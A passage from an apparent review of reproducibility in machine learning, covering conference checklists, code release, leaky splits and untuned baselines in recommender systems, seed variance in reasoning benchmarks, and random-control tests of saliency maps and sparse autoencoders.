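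Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose conclusions other people could reproduce or replicate rose from 28% to 64%. They did not test any papers for this. They took two success rates from an earlier study, 86% for papers with code and public data and 33% for papers with public data only, and weighted them by how common each kind of paper was:

2014: 0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 ≈ 0.28

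2024: 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The earlier study succeeded with six of seven papers of the first kind and five of 15 of the second. With so few papers, the 95% intervals for the success rates are wide, at about 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%. The calculation also assumes that both rates stayed the same for 11 years, so the estimate can rise only when more authors share code and data. A rise is therefore not separate evidence that results became more reliable.

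### What the checklists changed

At NeurIPS in 2019, authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted a paper and again for the final version. They marked each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The items included a clear description of the algorithm, the range of hyperparameters tried, and error bars. Authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, and said they had described how they ran their experiments for 89%. So in at least a quarter of submissions, authors must have reported experiments but seen no need for error bars.

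Thirty-four percent of the reviewers found the answers useful. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

Coakley and colleagues later tested whether conference checklists changed what authors report. They compared the yearly growth in reporting of seven items, such as code, pseudocode and the hardware used, before and after each of five conferences introduced its checklist. Growth was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than expected by chance (p = 0.84).

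Hardware reporting was the exception. The rate at which authors reported their hardware grew faster at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the growth rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. Reporting hardware takes one sentence, and a reader can see at once if it is missing.

The test is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. ICML introduced its checklist in 2023, so its growth after the checklist is the difference between just two years. ICLR has only an optional statement. NeurIPS has the longest record, with six years of data after its checklist, and five of the seven items grew faster in that period. At least five would do so by chance about 23% of the time if the items were independent, so this doesn't prove an effect. But the overall result doesn't rule out a modest one at NeurIPS, which took the checklist most seriously.

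Language-processing conferences adopted a similar checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed forms and found that authors reported hyperparameters and summary statistics more often after the conferences introduced it, and that submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers meet more of the checklist's criteria, but authors who notice the pattern also have a reason to tick "yes" when unsure.

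Few researchers have checked whether authors' answers on reproducibility checklists are true. In 2019, about 40% of NeurIPS authors said they had supplied code with their submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. For some of the rest, the reviewers may have overlooked the code.

More recent answers look careless. EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, published the checklists of its accepted papers for 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. Authors who answer "no" have to explain why, and 44.9% of these explanations were inadequate, often a few words or nothing at all. In 6% of the checklists, an answer to a sub-question contradicted the answer to its main question. Jinnath and Zhao did not check the "yes" answers against the experiments,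 so their figures are evidence of haste but give little indication of how many answers were false.

### Credit for checking other people's work

For the 2019 challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions chose 173 papers, about 12% of those that NeurIPS had accepted, and reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports. Many participants were students whose professors had made the challenge a course project. Pineau and colleagues did not calculate a success rate because most of the reports were too detailed to reduce to a pass or a fail. The challenge therefore left a public record of individual checks but no overall rate to compare with later years. In 2020 the organisers extended it to papers from seven conferences.

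The recommender systems conference RecSys went further and published reproducibility work as full papers. Said and Bellogín reviewed the 51 papers that its reproducibility track accepted from 2020 to 2025, with yearly totals of 2, 3, 3, 7, 14 and 22. At first, the organisers wanted reproductions and replications by people other than the original authors. From 2023 they also accepted datasets, software, new evaluation methods and surveys, and the sharp growth began that year.

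The number of papers that retested a particular earlier paper grew more slowly. In Said and Bellogín's list, seven of the eight papers from 2020 to 2022 were retests of this kind, compared with eight of the 21 from 2023 and 2024. In 2026 the organisers narrowed the track again, to retests and shared resources, and asked that retests produce new findings.

The track gives researchers a career reason to check other people's results, and some of its papers reach a wide audience. Rendle and colleagues' retest of neural collaborative filtering appeared there in 2020 and had 365 citations by February 2026. Said and Bellogín credit the track with better documentation and more sharing of code and data. But they found that its papers mostly use the same few datasets and measures as the rest of the field, so a result that passes a check there may still depend on those datasets.

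### Recommender systems after six years

Shehzad and colleagues used much the same procedure as the 2019 study of recommender systems by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, and their paper is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of baselines. They searched for recent papers on intent-aware recommendation, in which a model is designed to infer why a person is looking for something, and kept the 13 from the most prestigious venues. They got the code running for five of them (38%), compared with seven of 18 (39%) in the 2019 study.

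The close match is weak evidence that the rate stayed the same. With 13 papers, the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 64%, so a substantial improvement or a decline could have gone unnoticed. The two samples also cover different kinds of model. The second result is clearer. Shehzad and colleagues tuned their simple methods with 35 to 50 trials each, and at least one of these methods beat each of the five new models.

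One of the five, KGIN, came out in 2021 and uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts about the items, to work out the intentions behind people's choices. Its developers had published their code, data splits and scripts that supposedly held the best settings. The table gives Recall@20, the share of a user's hidden items that a method places among its first 20 suggestions.

| Method | Amazon books | Alibaba fashion |
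|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| Nearest neighbours (by item) | 0.164 | 0.122 |
| P³α (random walks on the graph of users and items) | 0.166 | 0.069 |
| KGIN, as published | 0.168 | 0.114 |
| KGIN, from the released code | 0.143 | 0.102 |

The released code did not reach the published scores on either of the first two datasets, and the developers did not resolve the problem when Shehzad and colleagues wrote to them. On the third dataset, of music listening from Last.fm, the code gave more than twice the published recall. This made Shehzad and colleagues suspicious, so they examined the data and found the leak between the training and test sets, which affected 73% of the users.

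They then merged the two sets, removed the duplicates and made a new random split, with 80% of the data for training. Several simple methods did better than KGIN on the new split. Their recall also rose, with item-based nearest neighbours going from 0.182 to 0.234. Recommenders usually leave out items that a user already has, so the simple methods may have been unable to suggest the leaked items, each of which would then have counted as a miss. If so, the leak had helped KGIN and hurt its rivals. The new split contains different test items, though, so the change in the simple methods' scores is only a rough guide to the leak's effect.

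The developers had fixed the embedding size for every model in their comparison, and they did not release the code for their baselines, data preparation or tuning. Such omissions are common in recommender systems research. Authors who release only the code for their own method do what is usually asked, but other researchers still can't check the part of the paper where earlier retests found most of the problems.

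Even when the code is complete, readers can miss that the models in a comparison were not tuned. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reran the published tests on a recommender benchmark called HuggingBench. Two models matched every reported score to four decimal places, and almost all the others came within 0.001 in recall. But the tuning software had ignored the learning rates that the original team listed, so every trial had used a default value. A version of KGIN adapted for the software scored 0.0004 in recall, about what a random ranking would get. The original team had also reported a near-zero score for it.

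Benigni and colleagues found much the same when they re-examined nine newer recommenders that appeared at a leading search conference in 2023 and 2024. All nine were built on diffusion models, which learn to recover data from noise and are best known for generating images. According to *Eval4DiRec* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), only a minority of the original results could be fully reproduced, and well-tuned simpler methods often did better.

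*Eval4DiRec* is an attempt at a lasting correction, a shared program that runs 14 diffusion recommenders on the same data and scores them the same way. The field already had shared programs, and Wang and colleagues compare theirs with seven earlier frameworks and evaluation studies. The retests suggest that researchers can still publish new methods without using one. A shared program can also contain faults, as the broken version of KGIN shows.

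### Cleaner splits

The evidence on data splits is thinner. Coakley and colleagues recorded whether authors described how they divided their data. The share who did grew by 2.2 percentage points a year up to 2018, but by only 0.4 points a year from 2019. An accurate description doesn't prevent leakage, and KGIN's split leaked even though its developers had published it. Publishing a split lets others find a leak, but researchers who reuse the split without checking it inherit the leak.

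One case from 2021 can't show whether leakage has become rarer. Machine learning conferences mostly let authors hold the test data, so they lack the protection of Kaggle's hidden test sets. In medicine, outsiders often can't check for leakage. Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review of 257 machine learning papers on medical imaging, of which only 16 shared their data or used public data.

### Seeds and error bars

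In deep reinforcement learning, earlier calls for more runs had changed little by 2021, when Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs were still normal. On the Atari 100k benchmark, most published results came from three or five runs, and few researchers had used 20. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the small numbers to the computation each run requires, and five or fewer runs did become common after researchers began testing on Atari games. Without a similar count of papers from after 2021, it is unclear how many researchers have adopted the statistical methods that Agarwal and colleagues proposed for small numbers of runs.

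Some of the same faults then turned up in research on language models, where reinforcement learning became a popular way to improve mathematical reasoning. In this method, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward for correct answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small open models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on tests that developers commonly used to report progress. One of these tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

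Henderson and colleagues trained a new agent for each seed, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues used models that others had already trained, so their seeds changed only the random choices a model makes as it writes its answers. They tested nine models 20 times each, and accuracy varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. They call this a standard deviation, but accuracy on 30 independently answered questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points (√(0.25/30)), so the highest figures are more likely to be the gap between the best and worst runs. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

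Developers had also added to the confusion by testing their models with different software, limits on answer length, and temperature settings, which control how random a model's word choices are. Changing only the temperature could shift a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its accuracy by up to 8 points.

When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the models under the same conditions, the gains from reinforcement learning shrank. Several teams had started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. The improvements they claimed all fell within the range of that model's own scores over repeated runs. This comparison is a little too strict, because an average of ten runs varies about a third as much as a single run (1/√10 ≈ 0.32), so a gain smaller than the spread of single runs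 can still be real. But Hochlehnert and colleagues' other tests also found little or no significant gain for these models. Reinforcement learning did more for models without earlier training in reasoning, and one of them, OpenReasoner-Zero, was consistently competitive.

Repeating a 30-problem test reduces the noise from random word choices, but it can't make up for having so few problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning did noticeably worse on the following year's competition. Hochlehnert and colleagues compare this drop to earlier cases of overfitting to a test set.

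Developers in this field had partly adopted the advice about repeated runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings developers used for 21 models. The reported score came from at least 16 attempts at each problem for 12 models and from five or fewer for eight, and they give no number for the remaining model. An extra attempt at 30 problems takes far less compute than an extra training run, and nobody in this comparison measured how much retraining the models would change the results.

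### Is cost the explanation?

A simple hypothesis is that rules lasted when they were easy to follow and others could check them, and did not last when they took a lot of work. Reporting hardware and linking to code are easy, and both became common. Training 20 agents for each game or running 50 tuning trials for every baseline takes a lot of computation, and few authors do it.

Other cases don't fit the idea that easy corrections last. Adding a licence file, which tells others how they may use the code, takes about a minute, and NeurIPS asks for one. Yet *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) compared the 2024 papers of three conferences and found the lowest share of licence files at NeurIPS. Explaining a "no" on a checklist takes only a sentence, but nearly half of the explanations at EMNLP were inadequate. Using the same temperature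 for every model takes no extra work. Retesting someone else's method can take months, but the RecSys track has grown or held steady every year since it opened.

Who gains from the work may matter more. A paper in the RecSys track counts as a publication, and code may bring citations. A well-tuned baseline makes the author's own method look less impressive, and readers usually can't tell whether the author tuned it. This explanation fits most of the six corrections, but with so few, it is easy to find one that fits. The fall in code release in 2025 also counts against it, since the link with citations remained.

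If the problem is that nobody checks results, checking could be made quicker. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability* proposes that authors submit their training logs, along with their model's predictions and a short script to score them. Five experienced reviewers tried this, taking about five minutes with a simple script and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one. The check would catch misreported scores, but it wouldn't reliably detect leakage or flag an untuned baseline whose score was reported correctly.

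In the table, a correction is lasting if researchers still follow it years later and it does what its designers wanted. It is partial if it meets only one of these conditions, or meets both only in some places.

| Correction | Cost to authors | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing code | Low | Partial | Links in 13% of papers in 2014 and 69% in 2024 (Coakley and colleagues), then a fall in 2025 (*Let's Strengthen Verifiability*); baseline code often missing |
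| Checklists | Low | Partial | Hardware reporting grew faster, most other items did not (Coakley and colleagues); 44.9% of explanations for "no" inadequate (Jinnath and Zhao) |
| Reproducibility tracks and challenges | High, but authors gain a publication | Lasting at RecSys | From 2 papers in 2020 to 22 in 2025, with a growing share of other kinds of work (Said and Bellogín) |
| More seeds and confidence intervals | High for training, low for testing | Not lasting in deep reinforcement learning up to 2021; partial in language models | Three to ten training runs still normal (Agarwal and colleagues); at least 16 attempts per problem for 12 of 21 language models (Hochlehnert and colleagues) |
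| Shared, tuned baselines | High | Not lasting | Simple methods beat all five recent models that ran (Shehzad and colleagues) |
| Clean data splits | Low to moderate | Partial, on thin evidence | Descriptions of splits grew more slowly after 2019 (Coakley and colleagues); leak in a published split (Shehzad and colleagues) |

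## Testing interpretability methods against random controls and simple baselines

An untuned baseline makes a new method look better than it is, and a weak comparison can do the same for an explanation. Suppose researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model's activations, and a second language model writes a label for each feature. The labels predict with 90% accuracy which passages activate the features, far above the 50% expected from guessing. But the same procedure gives 88% on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. So the 90%, though calculated correctly, is almost no evidence that the SAE has found concepts the model learned.

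A random control is a second run that measures how well a method scores when there is nothing to find. An explanation has to beat that score, just as a new method has to beat a tuned baseline. Metric learning needed such a control too, because untrained networks scored above 80 out of 100 on one of its standard measures. Interpretability researchers also need ordinary baselines, because a method that beats its random control may still do worse than a simpler tool for the same job.

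### Saliency maps

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision, were an early case. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps after each step. Maps made with two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. Maps made with GradCAM did change, as did maps of plain gradients, which measure how much the network's answer would change if a pixel changed slightly. The team then trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed this test too, while GradCAM and plain gradients passed. The failing maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines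 without any network or training.

People had chosen these methods partly because the pictures looked right. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, one of the methods, integrated gradients, still showed the outline of a bird, though the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

The result of a random control also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a modified test that uses images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks that learned to name only one of them. Both plain gradients and Guided BackProp highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A method can therefore fail on one set of images and pass on another, so the original test does not settle whether Guided BackProp works.

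### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. The first version was the ordinary trained model. In the second and third, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones, but the third kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which each token (a word or piece of a word) enters the network. The fourth was the model at its starting weights, before any training. The fifth kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The researchers expected labels for this version to do no better than chance.

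For each SAE, they picked 100 features at random and had a language model label them. The model then received passages with some tokens marked and judged from the label whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

On the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the fifth version scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for those four versions. On smaller models, the randomised versions had lower interpretability scores than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

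A random network still transforms the same input in the same way. The word "the" has its own input vector, so an SAE can learn a feature that is active on "the". A language model can label that feature correctly, and the label scores high. The fifth version removed this consistency, which would explain why its score fell to chance.

Heap and colleagues then looked for a difference that the scores did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the feature's total activation on each token. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, while in the randomised ones the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This fits the idea that trained networks build up more abstract concepts layer by layer. But entropy is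 only a rough sign of abstraction, because the fifth version had high entropy throughout even though it contained no concepts to find.

They conclude that a high average score does not guarantee that an SAE has found anything the network learned, and that researchers should routinely run randomised baselines. They do not conclude that SAE features are artifacts of the method. They write that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and that an SAE on a random network may accurately describe the little that such a network does. They also cite two earlier studies, on single-layer language models and on models of chess games, in which SAEs did better on trained networks than on random ones.

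### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model to check an SAE against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the truth exactly. The team compared each true direction with the closest one in the SAE's dictionary by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

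They also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

In the simpler experiment, every feature was equally common. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, counting a similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK allows only a fixed number of active entries for each input, while the other designs enforce the limit more loosely. Korznikov and colleagues think this looseness leaves the other designs more room to learn a wrong set of features.

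In the more realistic experiment, some features appeared in one input out of 16 and others in one out of about 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The uneven feature frequencies explain much of this result. The most common 9% of the features account for nearly 60% of all activations, so an SAE that learns only those can already reconstruct much of the data. The simpler experiment is stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data well without learning the right features, because there were no common features to favour and TopK's success shows that the task was solvable. But the true features were independent of each other in both experiments, and those of a real network probably are not.

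### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations, mostly from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. Each of their three baselines restricts one of these two parts and trains the other.

The Frozen Decoder keeps all the directions random and trains the encoder. The Frozen Encoder randomly fixes what each feature responds to and trains only the decoder and the activation thresholds. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The team had noticed that ordinary SAEs reach most of their final explained variance in the first 5% of training, when most directions have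 hardly moved.

They scored the baselines and ordinary SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, which resembled the one Heap and colleagues used, a language model labelled 200 random features, and a second copy predicted from each label which of 100 passages would activate the feature. For sparse probing, they took the single feature that best separated two groups of texts, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, and trained a simple classifier on it. For causal editing, they replaced feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to see whether the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving everything else unchanged.

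According to the paper's summary, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. They score 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives scores averaged over three seeds for one SAE design, BatchTopK.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
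| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Picking the best of several baselines for each test favours the baselines, much as publishing the best of Nova's 15 variants favoured Nova. Across two SAE designs and three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. The remaining 19 comparisons don't show that the baselines equal the trained SAE, because three runs can be too few to detect any but large differences. It would be more accurate to say that the baselines come close to trained SAEs on some tests than to say that they "match" them, as Korznikov and colleagues do.

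The baselines are also less random than their name suggests, since two of the three have a fully trained encoder. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the interpretability and probing tests depend only on that. The Frozen Encoder is therefore the strictest control for these tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. So the interpretability test can distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, at least on this layer.

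The Soft-Frozen Decoder also has a good deal of freedom. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. A direction that turns that far towards a true feature can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in this space. The decoder can therefore learn a lot about a feature without matching it exactly. This weakens the argument of Korznikov and colleagues, who calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 random directions is practically zero, and infer that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions efficiently. Their argument still has some force, because when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, probing fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

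On the other layers, causal editing could not show much about any SAE, because the scores were so close to what an edit that does nothing would get. Such an edit would score about 0.5, since it fails at the intended change but leaves everything else alone. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, one frozen SAE collapsed during training and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

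Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test separately.

### SAEs against simple ways of steering

Random controls can show that a score is worthless, but not whether a method is good enough to use. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts from automatically written labels for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and tested two layers in each of two models. Methods that needed labelled data got 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

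To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and had a language model rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so an answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one with a zero anywhere scores 0. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on some of the instructions and scored the best one on the rest.

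The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is scored by AUC, as in the civil-war studies, with 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions in plain words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning through small added matrices | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One learned direction per concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
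| SAE | The feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, supervised choice | The feature that best separates the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | A classifier that counts words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered the model best, and even the difference in means steered it better than the SAE. A classifier that counts words detected concepts far better than the SAE's labelled feature. The classifier had some advantage because a language model had written the example texts to include the concept, and such texts contain telltale words.

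The supervised row, which uses labelled examples to pick the feature, is the most informative for judging SAEs. Supervision raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The SAE often contained a feature that was active when the concept was present, but turning it up did not make the model write well about the concept.

Parts of the comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage. The automatic labels tend towards single words, and Wu and colleagues say that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores. For the smaller model, they used SAEs trained on the base version because none existed for the instruction-tuned version. ReFT-r1 was their own method, so its good result needs an independent check.

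### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The Google DeepMind interpretability team that built Gemma Scope had good reason to want SAEs to succeed. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team published mostly negative results on SAEs and said they were making basic SAE research a lower priority.

The team wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about, and chose detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. The hard part is generalising to unfamiliar requests. Some requests include a jailbreak, wording designed to trick the model into helping, and others look harmful but are innocent, such as a request to count the words in an alarming sentence. The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and different kinds of innocent requests that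 look harmful. They expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to ignore incidental patterns and so do better on unfamiliar data than a linear probe, which uses all the activations.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fitted them and did well on similar examples, but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team thought its SAEs might have had too little conversation in their training data, so it trained some on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. A probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

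The SAEs did help with one thing, which was finding faults in the data. Some features showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, and the team cleaned the data before running its comparison. Smith and colleagues point out that this probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on those differences, and that simpler tools might have found the same faults with more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did get similar results without SAEs when they looked for misleading patterns in data. The two studies share at least two authors, so they are not fully independent.

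*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that the gains disappeared when they searched hard for a strong baseline. They had hoped SAEs would win. In metric learning and recommender systems, by contrast, the people who left baselines weak usually stood to gain from it. Researchers who report against their own method are less likely to have neglected to tune it, so these negative results deserve more weight than a rival's would.

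The negative results on SAEs still cover a narrow set of tasks. Smith and colleagues write that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much, and that they were moved by the lack of convincing successes elsewhere. They expect SAEs to remain useful for exploring why a model behaves strangely, and do not advise everyone to stop working on them.

### A reply with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that people had chosen for their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of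 feature and tag. They tested each pair at 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions.

With these features, SAEs came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several of the forums. They scored far above the SAEs in AxBench but still below prompting. In one example of successful steering, the "alcohol" feature was turned up and the model correctly gave "Bonsoir" as the French for "good evening", then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The judge scored this answer 1.5.

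Jørgensen and Hansen chose their settings using one layer of Gemma 2 9B and seven of the 11 forums, and did not use a second layer until the end. That layer gave a similar improvement, so test-set feedback is unlikely to explain the gain. But they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different public set of SAEs, so the gain may be specific to Gemma.

AxBench's low SAE scores seem to come from both the feature labels and the choice of features, not from poor tuning of the steering strength. In their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say that they chose it separately for every concept. The stronger evidence against poor tuning is that Jørgensen and Hansen got much the same low scores as AxBench when they ran their own setup on 100 random features with the old automatic labels. The choice of features seems to matter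 as well as the labels, because features that the new procedure had picked steered better than random ones even under their old labels.

Choosing the best 50 pairs also changes the question. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random from the SAE's own labels and measured how well the matching features could steer, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used only the concepts that an SAE's features matched best. Someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular subject needs a feature for that subject, and Jørgensen and Hansen don't estimate how often a good one exists. AxBench also used supervision to find the best feature for a given concept, which is closer to this situation, but this didn't improve steering.

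Jørgensen and Hansen compared the SAEs with LoRA using the LoRA score from AxBench, and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. The same fault kept the contrastive loss's low scores in circulation for years. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than automatic labels, and LoRA might have improved as well. If so, the SAEs only matched the score LoRA got on a harder task.

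AxBench therefore underrated what SAEs contain, as Wu and colleagues partly conceded when they blamed the labels. But the reply does not show that SAEs can compete without supervision. One of their main attractions is that they find features without labelled data, yet Jørgensen and Hansen needed thousands of tagged posts to pick out the good ones. Anyone with such posts could also train a LoRA or ReFT-r1 on them directly. Neither team has run all the methods on the same tags to see which uses the labels best.

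### Are the features real?

If a random control scores nearly as well as an SAE, the SAE's score is not evidence that it has found the network's own concepts. The features may still be real, since a poor test can give real and spurious features the same score. Smith and colleagues give two possible explanations for their result. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE was right not to find one and the linear probe was using a mixture of many concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. They doubt that current SAEs come close to a true list of a model's concepts, and are unsure whether such a list exists.

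SAE features might be meaningful as groups even if single features are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with five features at a time. The trained SAEs beat the best frozen baseline by 3% to 8%, which Korznikov and colleagues consider too little to support the idea. On the BatchTopK SAE from Gemma's middle layer, though, the gap was wider with five features (0.85 for the trained SAE against 0.80 for the baseline) than with one (0.72 against 0.69), as one would expect if training did organise features into useful groups. They also object that researchers label and steer features one at a time, so group meaning would not justify the way people use SAEs.

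Jørgensen and Hansen's steering results are the best evidence here that some individual features are real. They labeled features by looking at when each was active in forum posts, and those labels then predicted what the model would write when they turned the features up. A coincidence in the posts would not usually produce that effect. But the Soft-Frozen Decoder also did well at causal editing, so a direction can change a model's output predictably even if training was not free to choose it. Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare against an SAE with frozen random parts. If their procedure also found 50 good pairs in such an SAE, the search through tens of thousands of directions would explain the result, and the trained dictionary would have added little.

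## Rerunning and re-executing interpretability studies

To test whether a method would give the same explanation twice, which a random control doesn't show, interpretability researchers have repeated their searches with new prompts and random seeds. In a few cases, other teams have run the code or tested the claims on another model. The results are harder to interpret than in reinforcement learning, where researchers compare a single score, because two explanations can have different parts and work equally well.

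### How researchers find a circuit

To look for a circuit, researchers treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. Its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. They then score each edge with a patching experiment like the one on the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum:

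S(e) = Y(run with edge e altered) − Y(ordinary run)

Here Y measures the model's answer, for example how much more strongly it favours "Paris" than "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". In the altered run, the model still gets the Eiffel Tower prompt, but edge e carries the value it would have had in the Colosseum prompt. The edge matters a great deal if Y falls from 4 to 1, and hardly at all if Y falls only to 3.9. Researchers average each edge's score over many prompts, and the edges with the largest averages make up the circuit.

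Exact scores take about two runs of the network for each edge and prompt, so 30,000 edges and 1,000 prompts would take 60 million runs. Most researchers therefore use an approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the change in the edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which Y responds to a very small change in that activation. This is like estimating the height of a hill from the slope at its foot. EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging the slope at several points on the way up.

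### Repeating the search on new prompts

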